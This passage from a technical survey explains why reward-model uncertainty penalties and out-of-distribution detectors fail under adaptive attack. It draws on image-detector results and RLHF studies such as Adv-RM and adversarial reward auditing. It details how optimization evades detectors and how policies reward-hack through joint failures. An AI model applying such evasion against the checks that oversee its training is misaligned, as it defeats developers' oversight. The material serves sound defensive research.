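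The detector most similar to an ensemble of reward models ran the classifier 30 times, with different random parts switched off each time, and flagged images on which the predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by merging it with the classifier as before, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that gradient descent worked badly because the merged function combined quantities on very different scales. They then drew several of the randomized networks and searched for an image that all of them assigned to the same wrong class. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed changes about five times as large as those needed to fool the classifier alone, though people still couldn't see them.

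Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". Its failure is the most relevant to disagreement penalties. The randomized networks disagreed about most altered images, but an attacker who searched for one that they all misclassified in the same way could nearly always find it.

### From altered images to unfamiliar ones

Many detectors of unfamiliar images rely on the classifier's confidence, which tends to be lower for images unlike the training data. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) point out that making the classifier confident in a wrong class therefore also fools the detector. Detectors that caught close to 85% of ordinary unfamiliar images missed up to 99.8% of those altered by an attacker.

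They also attacked a classifier that had gone through *adversarial training*, in which developers generate altered images throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. This classifier chose the class they wanted only 22.9% of the time when they altered familiar images, but 87.9% of the time when they altered images of pure noise. Training had protected the network around familiar images but not elsewhere. Similarly, making a reward model more robust on the kinds of answers that people have rated could leave it vulnerable on other kinds.

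In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked several common detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance. Ten steps of PGD with a bound of just 1/255 defeated them. One detector used outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar images that this detector wrongly accepted rose by 95.5 percentage points.

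By 2022, several groups had published detectors designed to resist attack. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested these detectors on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022). When they altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, every earlier detector scored below the 50% AUROC expected from guessing, and the best reached 41.5%. When they altered only unfamiliar images, several stayed above 50%, and the best reached 64.8%. An undefended detector, which used Mahalanobis distance in the features of a large vision model, had an AUROC of 99.5% on unaltered images. This fell to 49.5% when they altered the unfamiliar images and to 0.0% when they altered both kinds.

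### What adversarial training recovers

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also built a detector called ATD. It combines an adversarially trained feature extractor with a small network that learns to distinguish familiar features from unfamiliar ones, some of which come from a generator. Its AUROC was 94.3% without an attack, 86.2% when only unfamiliar images were altered, and 69.3% when both familiar and unfamiliar images were altered.

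ATD depends heavily on its robust features. With an ordinary feature extractor, its AUROC was only 14.7% when the unfamiliar images were altered, even though the rest of the detector still had adversarial training. The feature-based penalties of Zhang et al. and Yu et al. both use features from ordinary reward models.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show why a robust classifier isn't enough. Two familiar classes lie in the middle, and unfamiliar points lie in two corners. A network trained only on altered familiar points resisted attacks on those points, but an attacker could still alter unfamiliar points so that its detector accepted them as familiar. A network trained only on altered unfamiliar points resisted attacks on those but not on familiar points. The network had to train on both kinds of altered points to resist both attacks.

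Their detector, HALO, applies this idea to images. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over the six sets of unfamiliar images in their main experiment, with perturbations bounded by 8/255.

| Detector | Attacks used in training | No attack | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 96.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | On unfamiliar images | 96.7% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
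| ATD | On both | 88.0% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | On both | 91.1% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

Adversarial training makes detectors much more robust to attack, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images. ATD did worse here than in its original experiments, which used different out-of-distribution images.

The averages combine very different results for different collections. When only unfamiliar images were altered, HALO's AUROC was 89.0% for handwritten digits but 67.5% for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other things. Unlike an image attacker, who has to start from a given picture, a policy can choose what kind of bad output to write, so the detector's weakest category matters more than its average.

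*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) creates unfamiliar images for adversarial training by using an image generator to turn familiar pictures into similar-looking pictures of something else. It then trains the detector on altered versions of both. On CIFAR-10, RODEO's AUROC was 93.2% without an attack and 69.5% after 1,000 steps of PGD on both kinds of image. Two suites of stronger attacks reduced it to 69.0% and 68.8%. In the same test, a vision model without adversarial training fell from 99.5% to 0.0%.

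RODEO therefore recovers most of the performance lost to an attack, but it still ranks about 31% of pairs wrongly under attack, compared with 7% without one. Progress since 2022 has been uneven. In the same test on CIFAR-10, ATD scored 69.1% under attack, almost the same as RODEO, but on CIFAR-100 RODEO scored 64.7% and ATD 54.8%. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports a gain of about 7.5 points over the previous best method on CIFAR-10, averaged over ordinary images and five types of attack.

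The choice of training images can matter more than the choice of method. One RODEO experiment treated a single handwritten digit as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC under attack was 94.6% when it had trained on generated near-misses, 42.8% with unrelated photographs, and 11.6% with random noise.

Mirzaei and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a detector needs varied unfamiliar images in training. In the model, familiar images form a tight cluster around zero, and all the unfamiliar training images lie in one direction from it. The best detector draws a boundary halfway between the two groups. Unfamiliar images in the opposite direction fall on the familiar side, so the detector accepts them however far away they are. If the unfamiliar training images surround the cluster, the best boundary is a sphere, and the detector catches unfamiliar images in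 every direction. In reward learning, a developer would need examples of every direction in which a policy might drift, and many of these would be hard to anticipate.

### Smoothing the score

Adversarial training requires a new network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, instead protect an existing detector. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the median of the detector's scores, which for this method are higher for more familiar images. If the median s is above a cutoff c, ROSS adds a bonus for stability:

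final score = s + (s − c) · 0.05/m

Here m measures how much the 25 scores vary. The bonus reflects the finding that scores for unfamiliar images often change more when noise is added.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with only unfamiliar images altered, a standard detector that uses the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 3.8%. Smoothing it raised the AUROC to 52.7%, and the best smoothed detector reached 58.8%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, that detector still accepted 82% of the altered unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, the best smoothed detector had an AUROC of 44.7%, which is worse than guessing. HALO's 79.6% was measured on the same six collections, with the same bound and number of attack steps, so adversarial training seems to protect a detector considerably better than smoothing does.

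More noise protects better against attacks, up to a point. With one of the base detectors, a noise SD of 0.025 (on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1) gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% with one. At 0.1, the level in the main experiments, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%. At 0.25, they were 58.8% and 50.5%, so the detector was close to guessing even without an attack.

Even these figures may be too favourable, because the main attacks use the gradients of the original detector's score, not those of the smoothed score with its bonus. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues describe an attack on ROSS itself that averages gradients over the random noise. They ran it only at ε = 4/255 with five noisy copies, and it was weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They argue that the original score gives more precise gradients at this noise level.

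That may be correct, but a well-designed attack on ROSS should do at least as well as one that ignores the smoothing, because it could use any image the simpler attack finds. If it does worse, the search may simply have worked badly, as in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomized classifier. An attacker could also exploit the bonus, which becomes ten times as large if m falls from 0.05 to 0.005, by looking for images on which the score is both high and unusually stable. The 58.8% is therefore an upper limit on what ROSS would achieve against the best possible attack.

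### Testing on failures found without the detector

Throughout this research, designers make the mistake of showing that a detector catches failures that were found without using it, then concluding that it will catch failures in general. For example, OSAD's designers tested their detector with images altered to fool the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.3% in such a test, but only 54.4% when they aimed the attack at the detector.

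One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner examined relied on a statistical difference between original and altered images of handwritten digits. The difference came from the borders, which are nearly always blank in the originals and which existing attacks happened to change. An attacker could therefore evade the detector by leaving the borders alone.

In reward learning, the equivalent mistake is to train a policy on the plain reward, collect the outputs that exploit it, and count how many the detector flags. That training doesn't favour outputs the detector would miss. The outlier tests for the information-bottleneck penalty include evidence of this kind. It is useful evidence that the penalty could remove failures that arise without it, but it doesn't show which failures would arise with the penalty in place. In the experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, the hallucination probe missed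 far more hallucinations once reinforcement learning was under way.

An *adaptive* evaluation includes the detector in the attacker's objective. For an uncertainty penalty, this means training the policy on the penalized reward r − λu and then having an independent judge assess the outputs that score highest. Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting how many good inputs a detector rejects, along with how many bad ones it catches. A detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never rejects a good input, but useless if it rejects many. Similarly, a penalty that stops overoptimization by discouraging every unusual answer could be useless if it also discourages many good ones.

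A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works unless the attacker has tried hard. Sehwag and colleagues describe a defence for classifiers that seemed to work on a large image dataset until other researchers ran PGD for more steps and eliminated almost all of its benefit. For a policy, the comparable checks are training longer, lowering the KL coefficient and running several random seeds. Even if many attacks fail, ruling out a better one would take a mathematical guarantee.

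### How a policy differs from an image attacker

A policy has more freedom than an image attacker because no bound keeps its text close to a given starting point. Larger changes make image attacks much more effective. The best smoothed detector's AUROC fell from 81.0% at ε = 2/255 to 74.6% at 4/255 and 58.8% at 8/255. PGD also starts again with every image, whereas a policy that learns a style or phrase that lowers the penalty on one prompt can use it on thousands of others.

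When an attack can change an image only slightly, an altered picture of a digit is still a picture of a digit, so getting it past the detector proves that the detector failed. A policy without such a bound may turn a bad answer into a good one as it rewrites the answer to lower the penalty. Optimization against a reasonably accurate detector can therefore improve the outputs, at least for a while. Failures are also harder to measure without a bound, because someone has to judge the quality of each output.

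A policy usually sees only scores, not the gradients that PGD follows, and it can't change a word by 1/255 as an image attacker can change a pixel. This makes the search slower but not impossible. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service that returned only its scores, by estimating gradients from how those scores changed. Against ROSS, attacks without gradients didn't work reliably within the usual bound of 8/255, but they did with much larger changes, which a policy can make. A defence that works only by making gradients useless would do little against a policy that doesn't use them.

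The KL penalty also restricts a policy, but differently from the pixel bound. The earlier detector with 3,072 inputs allows a rough comparison. Suppose the reference policy changes each colour value by 8/255 in a random direction. Choosing the right direction every time moves the score by 30.7, but requires a KL divergence of 3,072 · log 2, or 2,129 nats. With 10 nats, about as far as best-of-n experiments usually go, an attacker can choose the right direction about 54% of the time and move the score by 2.5 on average. With 150 nats, the range of most PPO runs by Coste and colleagues, those figures rise to about 65% and 9.5.

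By this measure, the gradient attacks on images involve far more optimization than typical reward learning, so a detector that PGD defeats could still work as a penalty during a short training run. How long it works depends partly on how far the score of a typical bad output has to move. If it only has to move by 2, 10 nats are enough.

A KL limit restricts how improbable a policy's outputs can be under the reference policy, but those outputs can still be bad or strange. An image altered by at most 8/255 per pixel looks almost the same as the original, but the policies trained by Cohen and colleagues drifted towards saying nothing at all with a KL limit of only 10 nats.

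## What can be proved about detectors under attack

A mathematical guarantee can rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some image detectors and have also proved that detection is impossible under certain conditions. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, and whether a given result applies to a reward model for text depends on its assumptions.

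### Confidence far from the data

Many neural networks are built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its output follows straight lines that meet at a finite number of bends. Far enough from the training data in any direction, there are no more bends and the output follows a single straight line.

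Suppose a network sorts numbers into two classes, and its training examples of class B lie near x = 1. For positive x, it computes the log odds of class B as

3 · max(0, x) − 2.5 · max(0, x − 1)

At x = 1 the log odds are 3, so the network is 95% confident. Beyond that point the slope is 0.5, so the log odds rise to 8 at x = 11. Confidence there is 99.97%, although the network had no training data in that region. As x increases further, confidence keeps approaching 100% unless the last slope is exactly zero.

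*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for any number of inputs and classes, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves outwards in almost any direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in any linear region. Dividing the outputs by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, slows this rise but does not prevent it.

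Some other functions don't have this problem. If the log odds were 3 · e^(−(x − 1)²), confidence would also be 95% at x = 1, but it would be back to 50% by x = 4. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks built from such bumps around the training examples become uncertain far from those examples.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It applies even less directly to text. A reward model's inputs come from a finite vocabulary, and most current language models rescale their internal vectors at every layer and use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a reward model must give extreme scores to strange text, but it does show that good performance on familiar data doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar data.

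### Certified image detectors

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, removed the overconfidence by changing the network. They fitted one probability density to the familiar images and a wider one to a large general collection. If r is the ratio of the first density to the second, p is the ordinary classifier's probability for a class, and M is the number of classes, the new probability is

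(r · p + 1/M) / (r + 1)

Suppose there are two classes and one input variable, and the two densities are normal with mean 0 and SDs of 1 and 3. Even if the ordinary classifier is always 100% confident, the new confidence is 88% at the centre, 53% at x = 3, and closer to 50% further out. It approaches 50% in every direction because the narrow density falls faster than the wide one.

The same formula gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a region around any chosen image. Meinke and Hein computed such regions around 200 images of random noise, then attacked other detectors inside them. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack reduced the AUROC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance from 100% on ordinary noise to 0%, and that of a detector based on the averaged confidence of five networks from 96.6% to 0%. With the guarantee, the classifier's error rate rose slightly, from 5.6% to 5.8%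 on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

Noise is easy to separate from photographs, and these density estimates are too crude to give useful guarantees around images that resemble the familiar ones. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore uses *interval bound propagation*, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit in a network could take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and an attacker can set a anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3. The unit's output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence under any attack within the bounds.

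The limit can be loose because the method treats units as independent. If the next layer subtracts two units that always have the same value, the true result is zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.6 to 0.6. GOOD, a method from Bitterwolf and colleagues, reduces this slack by training the network to keep its upper limits low around unfamiliar images. It works very well when familiar and unfamiliar images are clearly different. A house-number classifier trained this way had a guaranteed AUROC of at least 97.3% against every unfamiliar collection in the main test, even when each colour value could change by up to 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training.

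CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are harder to separate. Enforcing the limits around every unfamiliar training image gave a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2% but lowered the AUROC without an attack to 70.0%, from 84.3% with ordinary training. Enforcing them around only the easiest 80% of those images raised the AUROC without an attack to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 42.3%.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided most of this trade-off by separating the two jobs. Their system, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a small certified network that estimates the probability f that an image is familiar. When f is low, the system moves the class probabilities towards equality. With K classes, its confidence can't exceed

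1/K + (1 − 1/K) · f

whatever the classifier does. If f stays below 0.2 throughout a region and there are ten classes, confidence there stays below 28%. The small network is piecewise linear, but all the weights in its last layer are negative, so f falls towards zero far from the data.

The table shows their results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar images. An attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.01.

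| Detector | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack tried | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | None |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | None |
| GOOD (80% version) | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD's AUROC under attack is close to its guaranteed minimum, so a stronger attack could lower it by less than one point. But that minimum is only slightly better than guessing, and on CIFAR-100 the guarantees ranged from 9.0% to 22.5%. Meinke and colleagues also found that no method could guarantee a useful rejection rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

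These guarantees cover small changes to each image in a given test set, but not an attacker who can start from a different image. Meinke and colleagues considered a stricter measure, the worst case over all unfamiliar images, but rejected it as uninformative because a single image with high confidence would bring it close to zero. A policy trained for long enough against a detector may find an unfamiliar text that likewise gets high confidence.

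### Why catching errors is nearly as hard as correcting them

GOOD and ProoD keep their accuracy partly because their guarantees cover only images that were unfamiliar before being altered. Guarantees for altered versions of familiar images have lowered accuracy much more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 90.1% for their own.

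Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector can handle changes to a familiar image at most twice as large as an ordinary classifier can. Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε around a familiar image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

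Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an altered image z within ε/2 of x, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label must be correct. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

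The search makes this classifier far too slow for practical use. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. A detector's claimed robustness is therefore suspect if it implies a classifier of unprecedented robustness. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For one detector based on Mahalanobis distance, the claims implied 81% robust accuracy, when the best classifier had 59%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

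Results for certified methods closely match the theorem. One certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at ε = 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at half that distance, ε = 4/255.

A similar argument applies to some errors in reward models. Suppose padding an answer doesn't change raters' judgments of it. If a reward model and detector together either correctly judged or flagged every answer with up to ten added sentences, a slow search could use them to correctly judge answers with up to five. If nobody can train a reward model that ignores padding, a claim that a detector catches all rewarded padding should also raise doubts. The argument only applies to edits that preserve quality, and changing one word can make a true answer false. It also doesn't cover bad answers that a policy writes from scratch.

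### When a detector can learn from familiar examples alone

Detectors usually have to learn to recognize unfamiliar data without seeing any examples of it. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this is possible. They count detection as learnable if a single learning method works for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in some broad family, meaning that its detector approaches the best available one as the number of familiar examples grows.

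A detector trained only on familiar outputs can't, in general, learn to make the fewest possible errors if the same output can come from both the familiar and unfamiliar sources. Suppose one short answer makes up 10% of familiar outputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and no other output comes from both sources. Accepting the answer causes fewer errors if less than a quarter of all outputs are unfamiliar, and rejecting it causes fewer errors if more than a quarter are. Familiar examples contain no information about that share, so the detector can't learn which choice is better.

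Even without overlap, learning can fail because unfamiliar inputs might lie in the gaps between the familiar examples, however many examples there are. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this is true even with no limit on the detector's complexity. They also proved that learning is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. One detector that works accepts an input only if the input is within τ of an example it has seen. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as it sees more examples.

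This rule would hold under unlimited optimization, because it would accept no bad outputs for a policy to find. But the assumption is hard to satisfy. An answer with one invented fact can be extremely close to a good answer, both in wording and in a reward model's features, so no useful τ separates the two.

The rule may also need an enormous number of examples. If familiar inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, five well-placed examples are enough. If the inputs fill a 128-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any one dimension, the rule needs 5¹²⁸ examples, or about 10⁸⁹. Real answers fill only a small part of their feature space, which could reduce the number greatly.

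Fang and colleagues also found that, for the kinds of neural network they studied, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text satisfies this condition, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁴⁰⁶ possible answers of exactly 512 tokens. But a detector can meet the definition of learnable by memorizing every answer it sees and rejecting all others. With any realistic amount of data, such a detector would reject nearly every new answer, good or bad.

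Detection is also learnable under more practical conditions, such as when there are only a few possible familiar datasets and a detector can handle all the unfamiliar data that might accompany each one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), by the same team, extends the theory to AUROC and similarly concludes that no single method works everywhere, so developers need to know something about the unfamiliar data they expect.

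### Provably pessimistic reward learning

Theoretical work on reward learning offers guarantees that concern text policies more directly. Most of these rely on a penalized reward r̃ that never exceeds the true reward r*. Write J(π, r) for a policy's average reward under r minus its KL penalty. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the penalized one. Then

J(π*, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ J(π*, r*) − J(π̂, r̃) ≤ J(π*, r*) − J(π*, r̃)

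The first step holds because r̃ never exceeds r*, and the second because π̂ maximizes the penalized objective. The KL penalties in the last expression cancel, leaving the average of r* − r̃ over the answers that π* writes. Underestimating other answers does no harm, so the rated data need to cover only the best policy's answers.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. The method compares each answer's reward with the average for the answers in the data, which removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. The bound then depends on the estimation error and on how well the data cover the best policy's answers. It requires the pessimistic estimate to hold for every prompt and every possible answer.

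A single joint failure can violate that last condition. If a bad answer has a true reward of −5 but a penalized reward of 4, and every good answer has a penalized reward of 3, training can favour the bad answer and the bound no longer applies. The theorem shows what a sufficiently pessimistic penalty would achieve, but finding such a penalty is the same problem that arises with detectors.

Other guarantees replace this condition with assumptions about features. For example, the penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* rests on the assumption that rewards are linear in the features. The theorem of Yu and colleagues also assumes linear rewards, and it requires a penalty weight proportional to the reward model's error in directions absent from the data. Developers don't know how large this error is, because measuring it would require ratings in those directions.

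*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) gives a bound that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data roughly halves it. The bound depends on an assumption about how well the data cover the features. According to the paper, a strict version of this assumption often fails in practice, and the paper uses a weaker one. The bound still grows when the data vary much less in some directions than in others. It could therefore stop being useful for a policy that moves in a poorly covered direction, even if there are many comparisons.

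### Guarantees for a limited search

None of the impossibility results rules out a detector that is good enough for a limited amount of optimization. The overconfidence theorem concerns inputs that move outwards without limit. The learnability results require success against every unfamiliar distribution in a broad family, whereas a developer knows which policy the search starts from. Tramèr's theorem shows that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification, but not that it is impossible. An ensemble's scores provably can't reveal an error that all its members share, but the search might never reach that error.

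For best-of-n, joint failures only have to be rare among the reference policy's outputs. If one output in a million is a joint failure, 512 samples have about a 0.05% chance of including one. This holds even if the detector would fail badly on text that the policy almost never writes.

A developer can also directly test the answers that the search selects. With the policy, reward model, detector and n fixed, these answers come from a fixed distribution. If reliable judges examine the selected answers for 299 randomly chosen prompts and find no bad ones, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of selected answers are bad for prompts from the same distribution. This guarantee needs no assumptions about features or distances, but it depends on the judges recognizing bad answers, and it no longer holds if the developer increases n or trains the policy further.

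## Training reward models and detectors on the outputs that fooled them

A developer can search for outputs that the reward model or detector misjudges, label them correctly, retrain with the new examples, and search again. Adversarial training of image detectors works the same way.

A reward function is usually static, while the system trained on it keeps finding new ways to exploit it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) therefore proposed making the reward function an agent too, which would look for cases that the system rates highly and a person rates low. This checker would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, and they warned that some bad behaviour might still fool several reward functions at once. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued that better reward models could in principle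 end this kind of exploitation. They considered the uncertainty over whether this can work in practice possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

### Searching with a second reward model

Asking people to label every suspicious output is expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model as an attacker, with the reward

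R₁ − λ · R₂, if R₁ > T

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and T is the average R₁ of ordinary answers to the same prompt. Outputs with R₁ no higher than T get a much lower reward. Maximizing disagreement alone could produce answers that both models score highly, one more than the other. The researchers therefore set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker's reward is highest for outputs that the second model scores very low. In a test with a gold reward model, weighting the two scores equally cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

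They then attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare the attacker's output with an ordinary answer in about 50 pairs per model. The judges confirmed that the attacker's output was worse in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. Outputs from policies that had trained too long on the same reward models succeeded only 18–24% of the time.

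The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked weakly or not at all on the others.

Language-model judges sometimes missed these failures. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the suspected failures in the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the outputs can fool such judges too. The judge and the 70-billion-parameter model both come from the Llama family, which may have made this more likely.

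### What retraining achieved

Bukharin and colleagues pair each of the attacker's outputs with an above-average ordinary answer and mark the ordinary answer as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeds.

On real preference data, policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's mean score, with or without a penalty for disagreement. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the peak gold score was only slightly higher, and the main gain was that the score declined less after the peak.

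The runs were fairly short. With the ordinary reward model, the policy performed best after about 80 steps on the real data. The evaluators were two language models and a reward model, and they could have missed some of the damage, as Llama 405B did when it judged the attacks.

The trained policies got worse with more than about 1,000 examples, perhaps because the attacker's outputs were too similar to each other and the reward model overfitted to them. The two rounds also tripled the GPU hours, from 224 for ordinary RLHF (32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy) to 672. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model.

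### Disagreement as a signal of quality

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models predicts an answer's true quality, as measured by the gold model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the initial policy (about 0.25% of the variance in quality) and −0.70 on the attacker's outputs (49%). The paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for R₁ − λR₂, so it is unclear which measure produced these figures. If it was R₁ − λR₂, the −0.70 partly reflects low scores from the second model.

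A penalty applied throughout training therefore adds mostly noise at first, since it lowers the rewards of good and bad ordinary answers alike. It becomes useful once the policy starts producing outputs on which the models disagree strongly. But the penalty pushes the policy back towards outputs with low disagreement, where disagreement is least informative about quality. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is better for finding adversarial examples than for penalizing a policy directly.

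That conclusion may be too strong, because a penalty could apply only to large disagreements. Adv-RM's filter keeps only outputs whose disagreement is at least 1.96 SDs above the average for ordinary answers. If disagreement on ordinary answers is normally distributed, a penalty that starts at that threshold would not affect 97.5% of them. It would still discourage the attacker's outputs, but a bad answer just below the threshold would keep its full reward.

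### The failures this search avoids

Adv-RM can't find outputs that fool both reward models, as its developers acknowledge. The attacker's reward even penalizes such outputs. For example, with λ = 10, if the first model scores a bad output at 3 and the second scores it at −2, the attacker's reward is 3 + 20 = 23. If both models score a bad output at 3, the reward is 3 − 30 = −27, which is lower than the −4.5 for an ordinary answer that both score at 0.5.

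The attack's failure after two rounds therefore shows that the attacker no longer found outputs that one model overrated and the other rejected. It gives no information about joint failures, including those caused by errors the reward models share. Retraining could even make joint failures harder to detect, because the new examples are outputs that the second model rejected. The first model learns from them to agree with the second, including where the second is wrong, so disagreement between the two becomes a weaker warning.

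### Whether surviving one search protects against another

A different search might still find failures after Adv-RM's stops finding them. Adv-RM looks for readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) dropped that restriction and found gibberish that leading reward models scored above answers from GPT-5, although they scored random gibberish low. The search used no KL penalty, so a policy trained with one would be much less likely to write such text, and a likelihood penalty might also catch it. Still, low scores on random gibberish don't imply low scores on gibberish found by optimization.

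Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how well training against some attacks protects a model against others. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter reward model against different attacks and then tested each copy on four. Three of the attacks edit a rejected answer for up to 512 steps and succeed if it outscores the preferred one. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

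| Reward model trained against | Typos and word swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word swaps | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

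Training against inserted sentences nearly eliminated vulnerability to them but gave little protection against the other attacks. The combined training gave the most robustness overall, but plausible word replacements still succeeded 97% of the time, although the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83.

The extra robustness also helped in reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on reward models of the same size, some of which had received the combined training. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained on the hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the other policy in 39.9%. The preferred policy also drifted less from the reference. A reward model can therefore be useful in training even though a determined attack on it nearly always succeeds.

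### Training a detector against an evading policy

The same loop can train a detector. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an attacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model while evading a detector that reads the reward model's internal features. The detector keeps learning from the attacker's latest outputs and from earlier ones it missed. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the detector and train a new policy on

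reward × a^γ

where a is the detector's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuinely good, and γ sets how severely it reduces the reward. The average estimate was 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits with similarly high rewards. At γ = 2, answers with these estimates keep 79% and 4% of their rewards.

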